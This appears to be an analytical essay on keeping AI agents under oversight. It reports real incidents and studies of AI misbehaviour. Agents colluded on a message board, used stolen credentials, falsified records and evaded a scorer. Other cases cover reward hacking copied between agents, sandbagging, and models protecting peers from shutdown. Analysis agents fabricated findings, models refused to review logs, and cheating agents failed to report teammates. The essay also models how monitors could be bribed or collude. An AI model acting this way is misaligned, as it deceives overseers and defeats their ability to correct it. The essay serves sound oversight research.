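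The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents often directed large teams of sub-agents. OpenAI supplied the model time for free, worth roughly $400,000 in total, or about $300 per transcript. At the investigators' request, it also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million. METR concluded that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

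It also listed three doubts about the result. First, an analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not realise this for some time. Second, another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. Third, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators could check only part of it.

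Another concern was bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent running the same model to review the case, it replied that the first account might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second review thus repeated the mistake and made it slightly worse, as we would expect if the model's errors are correlated.

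METR's last concern was that the analysis agents might have deliberately misled the investigators. It found no specific case of lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that the method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. That seems right to me, and METR concedes most of it. Using models from several developers would have reduced the risk but not removed it.

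Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for poor AI-generated material. He concluded that researchers lack good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing and why.

Noticing that something was wrong should have been much easier than working out the group's aims. If a monitor had an independent 1 per cent chance of flagging each of the 700 agents taking part, the chance of it missing all of them would have been 0.99^700, or less than one in a thousand. Working out the group's aims requires an investigator to connect thousands of messages that mean little on their own, and extra monitors that each read one transcript help less with that.

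Extra monitors also can't analyse records they don't have. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in some joint project. They learned that it was an agent's name on the third visit, when they had a fuller set of transcripts. Agents had also falsified some of the records. An automated search found 96 transcripts with falsifications, apparently made as small tests, but it missed several others, including one from the agent that had founded the message board.

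Part of the agents' concealment was a response to a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They expected the scorer to test whether they had used the permitted flaw, and many tried to defeat the check instead of giving up. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, stronger auditing gives agents that still break the rules more reason to conceal it, so the remaining violations are better hidden. If that carries over to real systems, p in the detection formula may fall as n rises. But rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model if evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents cannot learn in advance what the auditor will check. A developer may therefore gain more from keeping records that agents cannot alter than from adding monitors that read alterable ones.

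*How good are slop-vestigators*, a LessWrong post of September 2026, tested AI investigators more systematically. Other researchers had just published a human-led report about a second message board that OpenAI agents had created on a German wiki, along with the underlying data. Twelve models each received the same data, without web access, and were asked to work out what had happened. An AI grader compared their reports with 38 findings from the human-led report and also scored the summaries. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5 per cent.

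Models usually scored higher with more time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 per cent with ten minutes, 39 per cent with thirty and 49 per cent with two hours, so its score less than doubled with twelve times as long. Two models did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes. The scores may somewhat understate the models' ability, since the models had to keep to 3,000 words, far fewer than the human report, and a longer limit raised their scores a little.

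The OpenAI models were also much less likely than other companies' models to trace the agents to an AI laboratory. Bias toward OpenAI doesn't seem to explain this, because they were just as unlikely to do so when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic. Some weaker models from other companies did suggest a laboratory. This shared weakness is better evidence for mixing developers than the exam results are. Adding a second OpenAI model to the investigation would probably not have helped identify a laboratory, while adding a cheaper model from another company might have.

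### Hall and Thompson's test of AI auditors

METR's doubts led the researchers Andy Hall and Dan Thompson to measure how well AI auditors distinguish good behaviour from bad. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), they started with METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found misbehaviour in 1,676 of those.

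Most of the misbehaviour was either reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, or sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs worse than it can. In one case of reward hacking, an agent edited the function that graded its work so that every submission passed. Nearly all the sandbagging was artificial, because METR had told a model to underperform and then removed mentions of the instruction from its written reasoning.

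Hall and Thompson gave the transcripts to two models that METR had already tried, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and to three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They added a second set of transcripts, which showed risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They had wanted to include Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. Similar refusals affected the German wiki test, and METR ran into OpenAI's cybersecurity filters before OpenAI lifted them. Hugging Face had run into similar restrictions when it investigated the break-in.

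At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98 per cent of the reward hacking. GPT-5 was already more than a year old, and its score left newer models little room to improve. METR had earlier found that monitors needed to see an agent's written reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but not to detect reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code.

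These catch rates probably overstate how well the auditors perform. METR warned that its artificial examples were often obvious and that it had few natural ones, none of them severe cases of sandbagging. An agent that underperformed subtly might leave no evidence in the transcript for any auditor to find.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the 5 per cent setting suggests, because misbehaviour is much rarer among real agents than in the hand-reviewed transcripts, more than half of which contained it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of 8,600 coding sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in about another 2 per cent. In 10,000 sessions with a 2 per cent rate, an auditor that caught 90 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good ones would raise 180 true alarms and 490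 false ones, which a company could tolerate. But if only one session in 10,000 contained the behaviour the company feared, the same auditor would raise about 500 false alarms and at most one true one.

Hall and Thompson also found that false alarms increased the harder they tried to catch every real problem. They concluded that the models they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly all bad behaviour, but were extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The arithmetic supports them. If an auditor flags a share f of all transcripts, catches a share t of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share u of the good ones, the true rate of misbehaviour is

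(f − u) / (t − u)

If an auditor catches 80 per cent of transcripts that contain misbehaviour (t = 0.8) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest (u = 0.05), then flagging 6.5 per cent of all transcripts implies a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent, even though most of the flags are false. This estimate depends heavily on u. If the false-alarm rate were really 6 per cent, the same flags would imply a misbehaviour rate of only about 0.7 per cent. People therefore have to keep checking a random sample of the auditor's verdicts by hand, including transcripts it passed, however many AI auditors are added.

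## Who watches the monitors

A monitor that recognises a violation is useful only if it reports it, and adding more monitors does not help if they all prefer to keep quiet. Loyal monitors can also be dangerous, because they serve whoever commands them. Human supervisors raise both problems, and economists and lawyers have worked on them for decades.

### When silence pays

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor sees how well the agent works and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, the agent is a factory worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample. The principal is the factory's owner, who can base pay only on what the engineer reports, not on the true quality of the parts.

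The owner can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage if the worker has no way to reward the engineer in secret, since a lie would then earn nothing. But if secret rewards are possible, a fixed wage makes the engineer useless, because reporting a fault also earns nothing and the smallest favour from the worker is enough to keep the engineer quiet. In this extreme case, Tirole finds that the owner would do best to hire no supervisor.

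The remedy is to make reporting worth more than silence. In the version of the model that Tirole published in 1986, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so the principal can pay for each proven fault without inviting false accusations. In a simple form, collusion pays when

vL > r

where L is what the agent loses if the supervisor reports, v is the value to the supervisor of each dollar the agent spends on a bribe, and r is the reward for reporting.

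Suppose the worker loses a $1,000 bonus if the engineer reports a fault. The worker would spend up to $1,000 to prevent the report, but has to pay in gifts and favours, which the engineer values at 60 cents on the dollar. The largest bribe is therefore worth $600 to the engineer, so the owner has to offer more than $600 for a report.

Random second checks reduce the reward needed to keep the engineer honest. If the checks expose one silence in four and the engineer is fined $1,000 each time, the worker can expect to save only $750 of the bonus, and a $750 bribe is worth $450 to the engineer. Subtracting the expected fine of $250 leaves the engineer a gain of $200 from staying silent, so any reward above $200 is now enough.

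Competition between supervisors has a similar effect. Suppose there are no second checks, but four engineers inspect the same parts and the owner pays $200 to whoever reports a fault first. The worker has to spend about $333 bribing each engineer, because any of them could break the pact and collect the reward. That totals $1,333, more than the bonus, so the owner gets honest reports for a third of the original price.

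Harsher punishment of the agent has the opposite effect, because doubling L doubles the largest bribe the agent would offer. A system therefore has more reason to bribe its monitor if its developer permanently deletes systems caught misbehaving than if the developer pauses and repairs them.

Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen because they usually sided with their workers. The foremen did not need cash bribes to do this, and Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take other forms.

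Tirole argues that long relationships make it easier for supervisors to collude with the people they supervise, which helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. An AI developer could easily do the same by starting a fresh monitor for every task, with no memory of the agent it checks. Tirole also expects organisations to bind supervisors with impersonal rules, which leave them less discretion to trade for bribes. Developers would find that harder to copy, because a monitor with no discretion would miss misconduct that no rule mentions.

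*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes misreporting what an inspection found from agreeing beforehand not to inspect. In the second case, a corrupt supervisor doesn't have to lie. Similarly, an AI monitor that skims a log and reports that it noticed nothing may be telling the truth. Planted violations can expose both kinds of collusion, provided that the monitor cannot tell them from real ones.

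### What AI systems could offer each other

An AI agent might offer a monitor computing time, access to files, help with a task or its own silence in exchange for the monitor's silence. If copies of one model work as agents on some tasks and as monitors on others, each copy could benefit if all of them monitored leniently, and they would not need to communicate to start doing so.

A monitor that shares the agent's goals may collude without a bribe. Let s be the value that the monitor itself places on the agent's success. Collusion then pays when s + vL > r, and if s alone is larger than r, the monitor will stay silent even if the agent offers nothing. Adding monitors with the same goals does not increase the bribe needed in that case, because each of them would also stay silent without one. The four rival engineers kept each other honest only because none of them cared about the faulty parts.

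Researchers call one possible source of such sympathy *peer preservation*. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. Kahn (2026) concludes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that an AI supervisor may not assess another AI accurately if it thinks a bad review could lead to that AI's shutdown.

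The researchers do not know what causes peer preservation. Fortune (2026) quotes them as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Models might also be playing a role or repeating patterns from their training data. The scenarios were artificial, and Kahn contrasts them with work by Google DeepMind, which found that models in earlier tests mostly stopped trying to preserve themselves when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. But Dawn Song, who led the peer preservation research, said her team's prompts contained no such language.

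In Tirole's terms, these models behaved as if s were well above zero. A developer could reduce this effect by asking a monitor only whether an action fits the agent's task and having people decide separately what happens to the agent, though a capable monitor might still guess the consequences. The effect was stronger toward models that had cooperated in the past, which is another reason to use monitors that have had no dealings with the agent.

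Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to openly refuse work that would shut down the other model, arguing that doing so would be unethical. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false report because the operator can see that the case needs another monitor.

The reward r is as hard to apply to AI systems as the bribe. A developer can make a model more likely to report by rewarding it for reporting during training, but this works by shaping the model's habits, not by paying it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) questions whether incentives designed for people will work on AI agents, because a system may not care about money, freedom or reputation. The paper adds that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence rather than motivation, and a reward for honesty cannot fix that.

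### Guards who watch one another

If every monitor needs a monitor, the chain never ends. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The lecture begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a husband who puts his wife under guard will have to guard the guards. Hurwicz thinks Juvenal was too pessimistic and describes several ways the chain can end.

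Some enforcement needs no guard. A car park can have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. An environment that cuts an AI agent off from the internet works similarly, as long as it has no security holes. A chain of monitors can also end with a person of integrity, whom Hurwicz calls an "intervenor". Well-functioning societies try to pick such people as judges.

A chain of monitors can also end with people who follow their own interests. Hurwicz gives the example of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials broke the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Planted violations serve as sting operations for AI monitors. But a developer that finds a disloyal monitor must admit that its own product failed, so its interests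 are more mixed than those officials' were.

Finally, three guards are enough if they watch each other in a circle. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Hurwicz says this works if being watched makes the guards behave honestly, but that is in doubt if all three are copies of one AI model. Systems from three competing developers would work better.

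Institutions already have people watch each other. Kolt quotes the economist Hal Varian, who observed that authorities offer rewards to citizens who turn in criminals and employers form committees whose members work side by side. These schemes draw on things that neighbours and colleagues often know but their superiors do not. AI agents that share a workspace may likewise know more about each other than any outside monitor does.

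The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that collusion among many AI systems is fragile under conditions that developers can largely choose. Collusion becomes harder when the systems differ in their training and knowledge, have few ways to communicate and keep no memory between tasks. It fails if one of them reports it. These conditions are commercially difficult for developers to maintain because customers like agents that remember past work and communicate freely with each other.

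Brin would go further and make AI systems compete to expose each other's faults. The rewards might include memory, processor space or access to resources in the physical world. Systems that grow while behaving well would earn the right to reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, so that none becomes too large to compete fairly.

These prizes could break up a pact as the $200 did, but only among systems that want memory and processor space. Kolt relays a warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that an AI programmed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Brin's monitors would have a reason to accuse innocent rivals, and the most successful accusers would grow the most powerful. Brin's scheme therefore depends on Tirole's condition that supervisors cannot forge evidence. To meet it, the scheme would need logs that no AI could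 alter and someone trustworthy to read them.

### The Godzilla objection

John Wentworth thinks relying on one AI to control another is a mistake. In *Godzilla Strategies*, he compares it to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. Researchers can list the ways this might fail and design a safeguard against each, but he thinks the mayor of Tokyo should still refuse, even if the mayor cannot name a problem the researchers have missed.

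The argument behind the joke is that such plans are brittle. Something unexpected always goes wrong, so a good plan leaves room to notice and recover. People use AI monitors because they cannot spot the relevant problems themselves, so if the monitor fails, nobody will notice. Wentworth makes the same argument about debates between AIs and using one AI to build the next.

A commenter who works on data storage replied that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Storage systems detect and correct their own errors so well that each generation can use hardware that fails more often. The commenter suggested limiting a monitor's output to a decision on whether to shut down the other AI. If the monitor failed, people would be no worse off than without it, apart from its cost and the danger that they had grown careless.

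Wentworth answered that storage engineers can use information theory to calculate exactly how many errors a given code will catch. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. He also expected many monitors to fail together when a system's way of thinking changed, even if none of them meant to deceive anyone.

Restricting the monitor to a single decision answers part of the objection, because it prevents a disloyal monitor from causing new kinds of harm. It doesn't help if the monitor stays silent. Whether people would then be worse off than with no monitors depends on how they behave. A company that would have run 100 agents without monitors may run 10,000 with them, and if the monitors don't work, it has a hundred times as many unwatched agents.

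Wentworth later narrowed his claim, saying he mainly objected to plans that rely primarily on one AI to save people from another. He was more open to using AI as a research assistant whose work people check. His narrower objection leaves room for monitors as one safeguard among several, a smaller role than the comparison with city police suggests.

Another commenter argued that weaker parties benefit when those with more knowledge or power compete. Shoppers do better when companies compete, citizens when politicians fear losing an election, and small states when several great powers want their support. The commenter added that splitting a given amount of AI capability between two rivals creates no new dangers, and that people can favour whichever rival treats them better.

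Wentworth replied that humans in such a contest would be like a fly buzzing around fighting giants, and that their support would be worth too little for either giant to avoid stepping on them. Wentworth and the commenter could both be right at different times. While AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and permission to operate, human support is valuable and rivalry gives people leverage. The commenter's examples of shoppers and voters offer little comfort about a period when AI systems can get all of those for themselves, because shoppers and voters have something that companies and politicians need.

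### Cheating that spreads without a pact

AI agents can also corrupt each other by example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass by breaking these rules.

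Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Both the example and its approval influenced the agents. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents shown an accepted cheat often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying it. But many also copied cheats marked as rejected, probably because the record contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass.

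The most important experiment for monitoring used an AI reviewer that ran on the same model as the agents, GPT-5.6 Luna. The reviewer was excellent by the usual measure, approving only 1 of 172 cheats, and it showed no favour to copies of its own model. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves, because rejecting a cheat did not remove it from view.

Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours, and made one agent in each network cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The cheating did not always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

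Warnings helped if they came early. In one experiment where the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after a teammate posted one in the team chat, and 2 after two warnings. In another, 20 per cent of agents cheated after the same warning when the record did not label the cheat, but 82 per cent did when it marked the cheat as accepted. A monitor that reads the day's logs in the evening could therefore catch every cheat too late to stop the spread. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

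The results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, which made cheating unusually tempting. The percentages therefore show how fast cheating can spread once it starts, but they are weak evidence of how often it starts in ordinary work.

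These findings are more consistent than they first appear with Barak's judgement, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, that models show no very significant scheming or collusion. Vaid's reviewer caught almost every cheat, and the agents made no deal with it or with each other. But Barak wrote in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents used their message board to work together on fooling their scorer, which was large-scale collusion among monitored systems. No comparable case is known of a monitor covering for the system it watched, though successful cases would be the hardest to find. Barak said that researchers need to keep tracking the question.

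### Whether models report each other

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 looked at what AI agents do when they come across another AI's misconduct. In Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, three copies of one model worked with a fourth team member whose messages the researchers had written. All three copies had coding tasks they could not complete honestly. In 140 of the 420 teams, the fourth member announced that it had cheated and that everyone did it.

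In those teams, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about the cheating teammate in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports, compared with 0 to 20 per cent for the other five models. The two Claude models never cheated, while the other five cheated in 77 to 100 per cent of cases. Seven models are weak evidence of a general pattern, but an agent that has cheated has an obvious reason not to draw attention to a teammate that did the same.

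An agent sometimes failed to report its teammate's cheating because it did not know about it. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work as soon as the tests passed, so it never opened the team chat and could not have known about the cheat. Gemini 3.6 Flash, by contrast, opened the chat in 96 per cent of the cases where there was a message to read, but still seldom or never reported the cheat.

Ozer and colleagues also told half the teams that a human auditor would review the chat. This made no reliable difference to reporting. Among agents that expected an auditor, 31 per cent mentioned the cheat, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Agents that expected an auditor also posted about their own tasks twice as often, although their instructions forbade it. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so some agents may have been trying to tell the auditor about it.

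Directly asking models to report hidden messages works much better than letting them know that someone is watching. Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, gave four models simple jobs, such as checking a reservation, on a simulated notice board. Some boards also contained a message to a different AI, for example asking it to cancel the booking and hide the change. When these harmful messages were in plain text, the models told their user about them in 16 of 128 sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers added one sentence asking the models to mention such messages, they did so in 127 of 128 sessions.

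For messages in a simple cipher, the request raised the number from 0 to 70 of 128. The provider's filters stopped many of Claude's sessions before they finished. Some models could not read the cipher, so reporting depends on whether a model can understand the messages as well as whether it is willing to report them.

One sentence produced a large improvement in plain text, which suggests that many agents fail to report because nobody has made reporting part of their job. Developers could give every working agent this duty and gain thousands of extra witnesses at almost no cost. However, the messages in Guey and colleagues' study came from strangers. Nobody has yet shown that the same sentence would make a GPT or Gemini model report a teammate whose cheating it had copied.

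### The people who command the monitors

Even when a monitor reports everything it finds, someone receives those reports. The Planned Obsolescence post about police cars argues that dependence on AI for protection could make the leading AI company extremely powerful. Software owners will need AI to find flaws before attackers do, auditors will need it to follow fast and complicated frauds, and armies will need it against other armies' AI, so they will all have to trust whoever supplies it.

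Today several companies offer models of similar ability, so a customer who distrusts one can use another. According to the blog, this will probably change if AI begins to speed up AI research. If capability doubles once a year, a company that is three months ahead has a model about 19 per cent more capable than its rivals'. If capability doubles every month, its model is eight times as capable. Rivals' models might then be unable to check the leader's. If Claude were the leading model, for example, the public might have to rely on it for protection from itself.

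If such a system secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, a government that used it would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company could also keep its best model for itself. Planned Obsolescence considers trying to keep several companies level, but notes that a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety. It prefers two other remedies:

- Companies would have to sell any model that they use internally.
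- Companies would have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone to secretly train them otherwise.

The rule on sales would let police forces, rivals and researchers buy monitors as capable as the company's own agents. It might also let criminals buy them. It offers little protection without the rule on loyalty, because a police force could buy a model that secretly serves someone else. Both rules need an outside body to verify compliance. Planned Obsolescence does not explain how inspectors would recognise a hidden loyalty, which is the same problem that a disloyal monitor poses.

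A government that controls the monitors could be as dangerous as a company. Barak's example in "four fake graphs" is "a country of IRS agents in a datacenter", a state with unlimited AI tax inspectors. Few people object to tax collection, but the number of officials has always limited how closely a state can watch its citizens. A secret police force also needs thousands of people to follow orders, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. AI monitors would remove the limit on numbers, and if they were trained to be perfectly loyal, they would not refuse orders.

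Monitors built for defensive co-scaling could also be used for surveillance. With a different instruction, a monitor that checks an agent handling someone's letters and bank account could search them for political opinions or plans for a strike. The data-storage engineer's restriction, which lets a monitor only raise an alarm, would help here too, because an alarm reveals much less than a written summary. But people cannot check an alarm without seeing some of the evidence, so somebody would still lose some privacy in each investigation.

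Kolt calls using AI agents to monitor other agents promising but "potentially perilous". The monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and if they lead people to trust and use agents more, any failure could do broad and lasting damage. Monitoring also only identifies problems, so someone else still has to stop the agent, compensate the victims and decide who is liable.

Much of the oversight of police comes from other institutions. A court can refuse a search warrant, exclude illegally obtained evidence and convict an officer who breaks the law. Voters can remove a mayor who protects a corrupt police chief. Hurwicz treats voters as the guardians at the top of the chain because they have both the power and a reason to act. Independent inspectors can examine a department's files without its chief's permission.

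AI monitors face few outside checks so far. The company that owns a monitor usually also owns the agents it watches, writes its instructions, receives its alarms and decides which to publish. The company doesn't need a warrant to read its own agents' logs, although privacy law may restrict what it does with them. Customers can leave, but they seldom learn what the monitors found. Kolt notes that the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of AI systems and, in certain contexts, human oversight. Those requirements do not by themselves show that a monitor is loyal.

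METR's investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face came closest to an outside inspection. METR published serious doubts about its own findings, which a company's internal team might have kept quiet. But it worked on OpenAI's premises, used an OpenAI model and, at first, saw only transcripts that OpenAI had selected. A police inspector who relied this heavily on the department would have trouble convincing the public. An inspector of AI monitors would need a legal right to complete records, models from more than one developer, and permission to plant violations without warning the company.

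## Keeping monitors in step with growing capability

A set of monitors that works well today can become inadequate within a year, even if every monitor is loyal, because the agents they watch grow in number, capability and speed. To keep up, a developer has to run more monitors, make them more capable, keep checking the same share of activity, and respond to alarms faster.

Falling behind on one of these can cancel progress on the others. Suppose monitors check 90 per cent of agents' actions and recognise 80 per cent of the harmful ones they check, and the company responds in time to 70 per cent of those they recognise. This prevents about 50 per cent of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). If the company doubles the number of agents without adding monitors, the monitors check only 45 per cent of actions, and the share of harm prevented falls to about 25 per cent. Even if the monitors then recognised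 every harmful action they checked, that share would rise to only about 32 per cent.

As agents get faster, a monitoring system's response can become too slow even if the monitors haven't changed. If an agent takes an hour to get from its first suspicious step to a harmful one, a 40-minute response is fast enough. If the next agent works twice as fast, the same response comes ten minutes too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews actions afterwards from interventions that block them. Faster agents make blocking more important, but a monitor that blocks actions has to decide quickly, and every legitimate action has to wait for its decision.

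### What a delay costs

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that horizons on largely software tasks double every 3.6 months. If a monitor runs on a model t months older than the agent's, then

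monitor's horizon / agent's horizon = 2^(−t/3.6)

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to about 27 hours. For an agent at that level, the formula gives:

| Monitor's delay | Share of the agent's horizon | Monitor's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 22 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50% | 13.5 hours |
| 6 months | 31% | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10% | 2.7 hours |

Testing adds to the delay. Suppose a developer tests each model for three months before trusting it as a monitor, and replaces its monitor every six months. The monitor's horizon is 56 per cent as long as the newest agent's when it enters service, and only 18 per cent as long by the time the developer replaces it. Replacing it every three months would raise the minimum to 31 per cent. Skipping the tests would raise it further, but the developer would know less about whether the monitor was loyal.

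These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its original tasks and 89 days with a revised set. Using the revised set would lower the estimate of a year-old monitor's horizon from about 10 to 6 per cent of the agent's. With the seven-month doubling time that METR first published in 2025, the estimate would be 30 per cent.

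Horizon is also only a proxy for skill at monitoring, and estimates of it are imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but a developer could still struggle to tell whether its monitor was one doubling behind or two. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. For tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

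A monitor also needs to be right far more than half the time. According to METR's note, measuring a horizon at 99 per cent reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. Current benchmarks fall well short of that.

Most of the tasks behind the trend have answers that a computer can check, whereas monitoring often takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging an agent's plan seems more like these two tasks than like writing a program that passes a test. So a monitor could match an agent's time horizon and still fall behind at monitoring it. But checking work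 is often easier than doing it, so a monitor may not need the agent's full horizon.

### A fixed share of computing power

Barak's constant compute allocation is a response to a different plan, in which a developer would build an AI as good as expert AI researchers, use it to solve alignment, and only then release powerful systems. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak doubts there will be time for this, because AI abilities develop unevenly and many companies compete. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, he argues, powerful agents will already be at work throughout the economy.

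Barak also expects safety to depend on many partial measures, some of which take years to put in place. Better ways to find software flaws achieve little if developers cannot deliver patches securely. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI scientist that discovered a better monitor would face similar delays in getting it adopted.

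Some safety work may still be worth doing early, because research produces knowledge that lasts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one version of the model, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, reduces this to 51 per cent. If the initial chance is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody can yet check.

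A developer can do safety research in advance, but extra monitoring one month can't make up for none the next. A sensible budget could therefore put extra compute into safety research early while always keeping enough for monitoring.

How much is enough depends on the cost of a check. Let x be the share of compute that goes to monitoring, with the rest going to agents. Let w be the cost of performing an action and c the cost of checking it. With total compute T, agents perform (1 − x)T/w actions and monitors can check xT/c of them. The share they can check, up to 100 per cent, is

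coverage = [x / (1 − x)] × (w / c)

Total compute cancels out. A fixed share can therefore maintain full coverage through any amount of growth, but only if the cost of checking an action grows no faster than the cost of performing it. (A share with room to spare would last for a while even if checking became relatively more expensive.)

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports on a system that OpenAI introduced for its riskiest work in August 2026. If c is 20 per cent of w, as that overhead suggests, monitoring needs one-sixth of the combined compute. If checking then became relatively more expensive, coverage would fall quickly unless the share rose:

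| Cost of checking relative to acting | Share needed for full coverage | Coverage if the share stays at one-sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 25% |
| 1.6 | 62% | 13% |

Longer tasks could raise c/w, the cost of checking relative to the cost of the work. If a monitor needs to read each step only once, a task ten times as long costs about ten times as much to check, and the ratio stays the same. But if the monitor has to compare each step with every earlier one to detect a hidden plan, the cost of checking rises about a hundredfold. Cheaper agents could also raise the ratio. If a developer halves the cost of running its agents but still needs an expensive model to check them, c/w doubles.

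Even monitoring every action doesn't guarantee constant safety, because the ratio of monitoring needed for safety may rise and more violations go undetected as the number of actions grows. A fixed share of monitoring is easy to state and audit, but a developer should treat it as a minimum and raise it when test results get worse.

### EleutherAI's model of the race

The calculations so far assume that the agents' behaviour stays constant. But AI systems increasingly help to build both their successors and the monitors, so a failure of oversight in one generation can weaken oversight of the next. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, models this process in *Dynamical models of AI governability*, written mainly by David Johnston.

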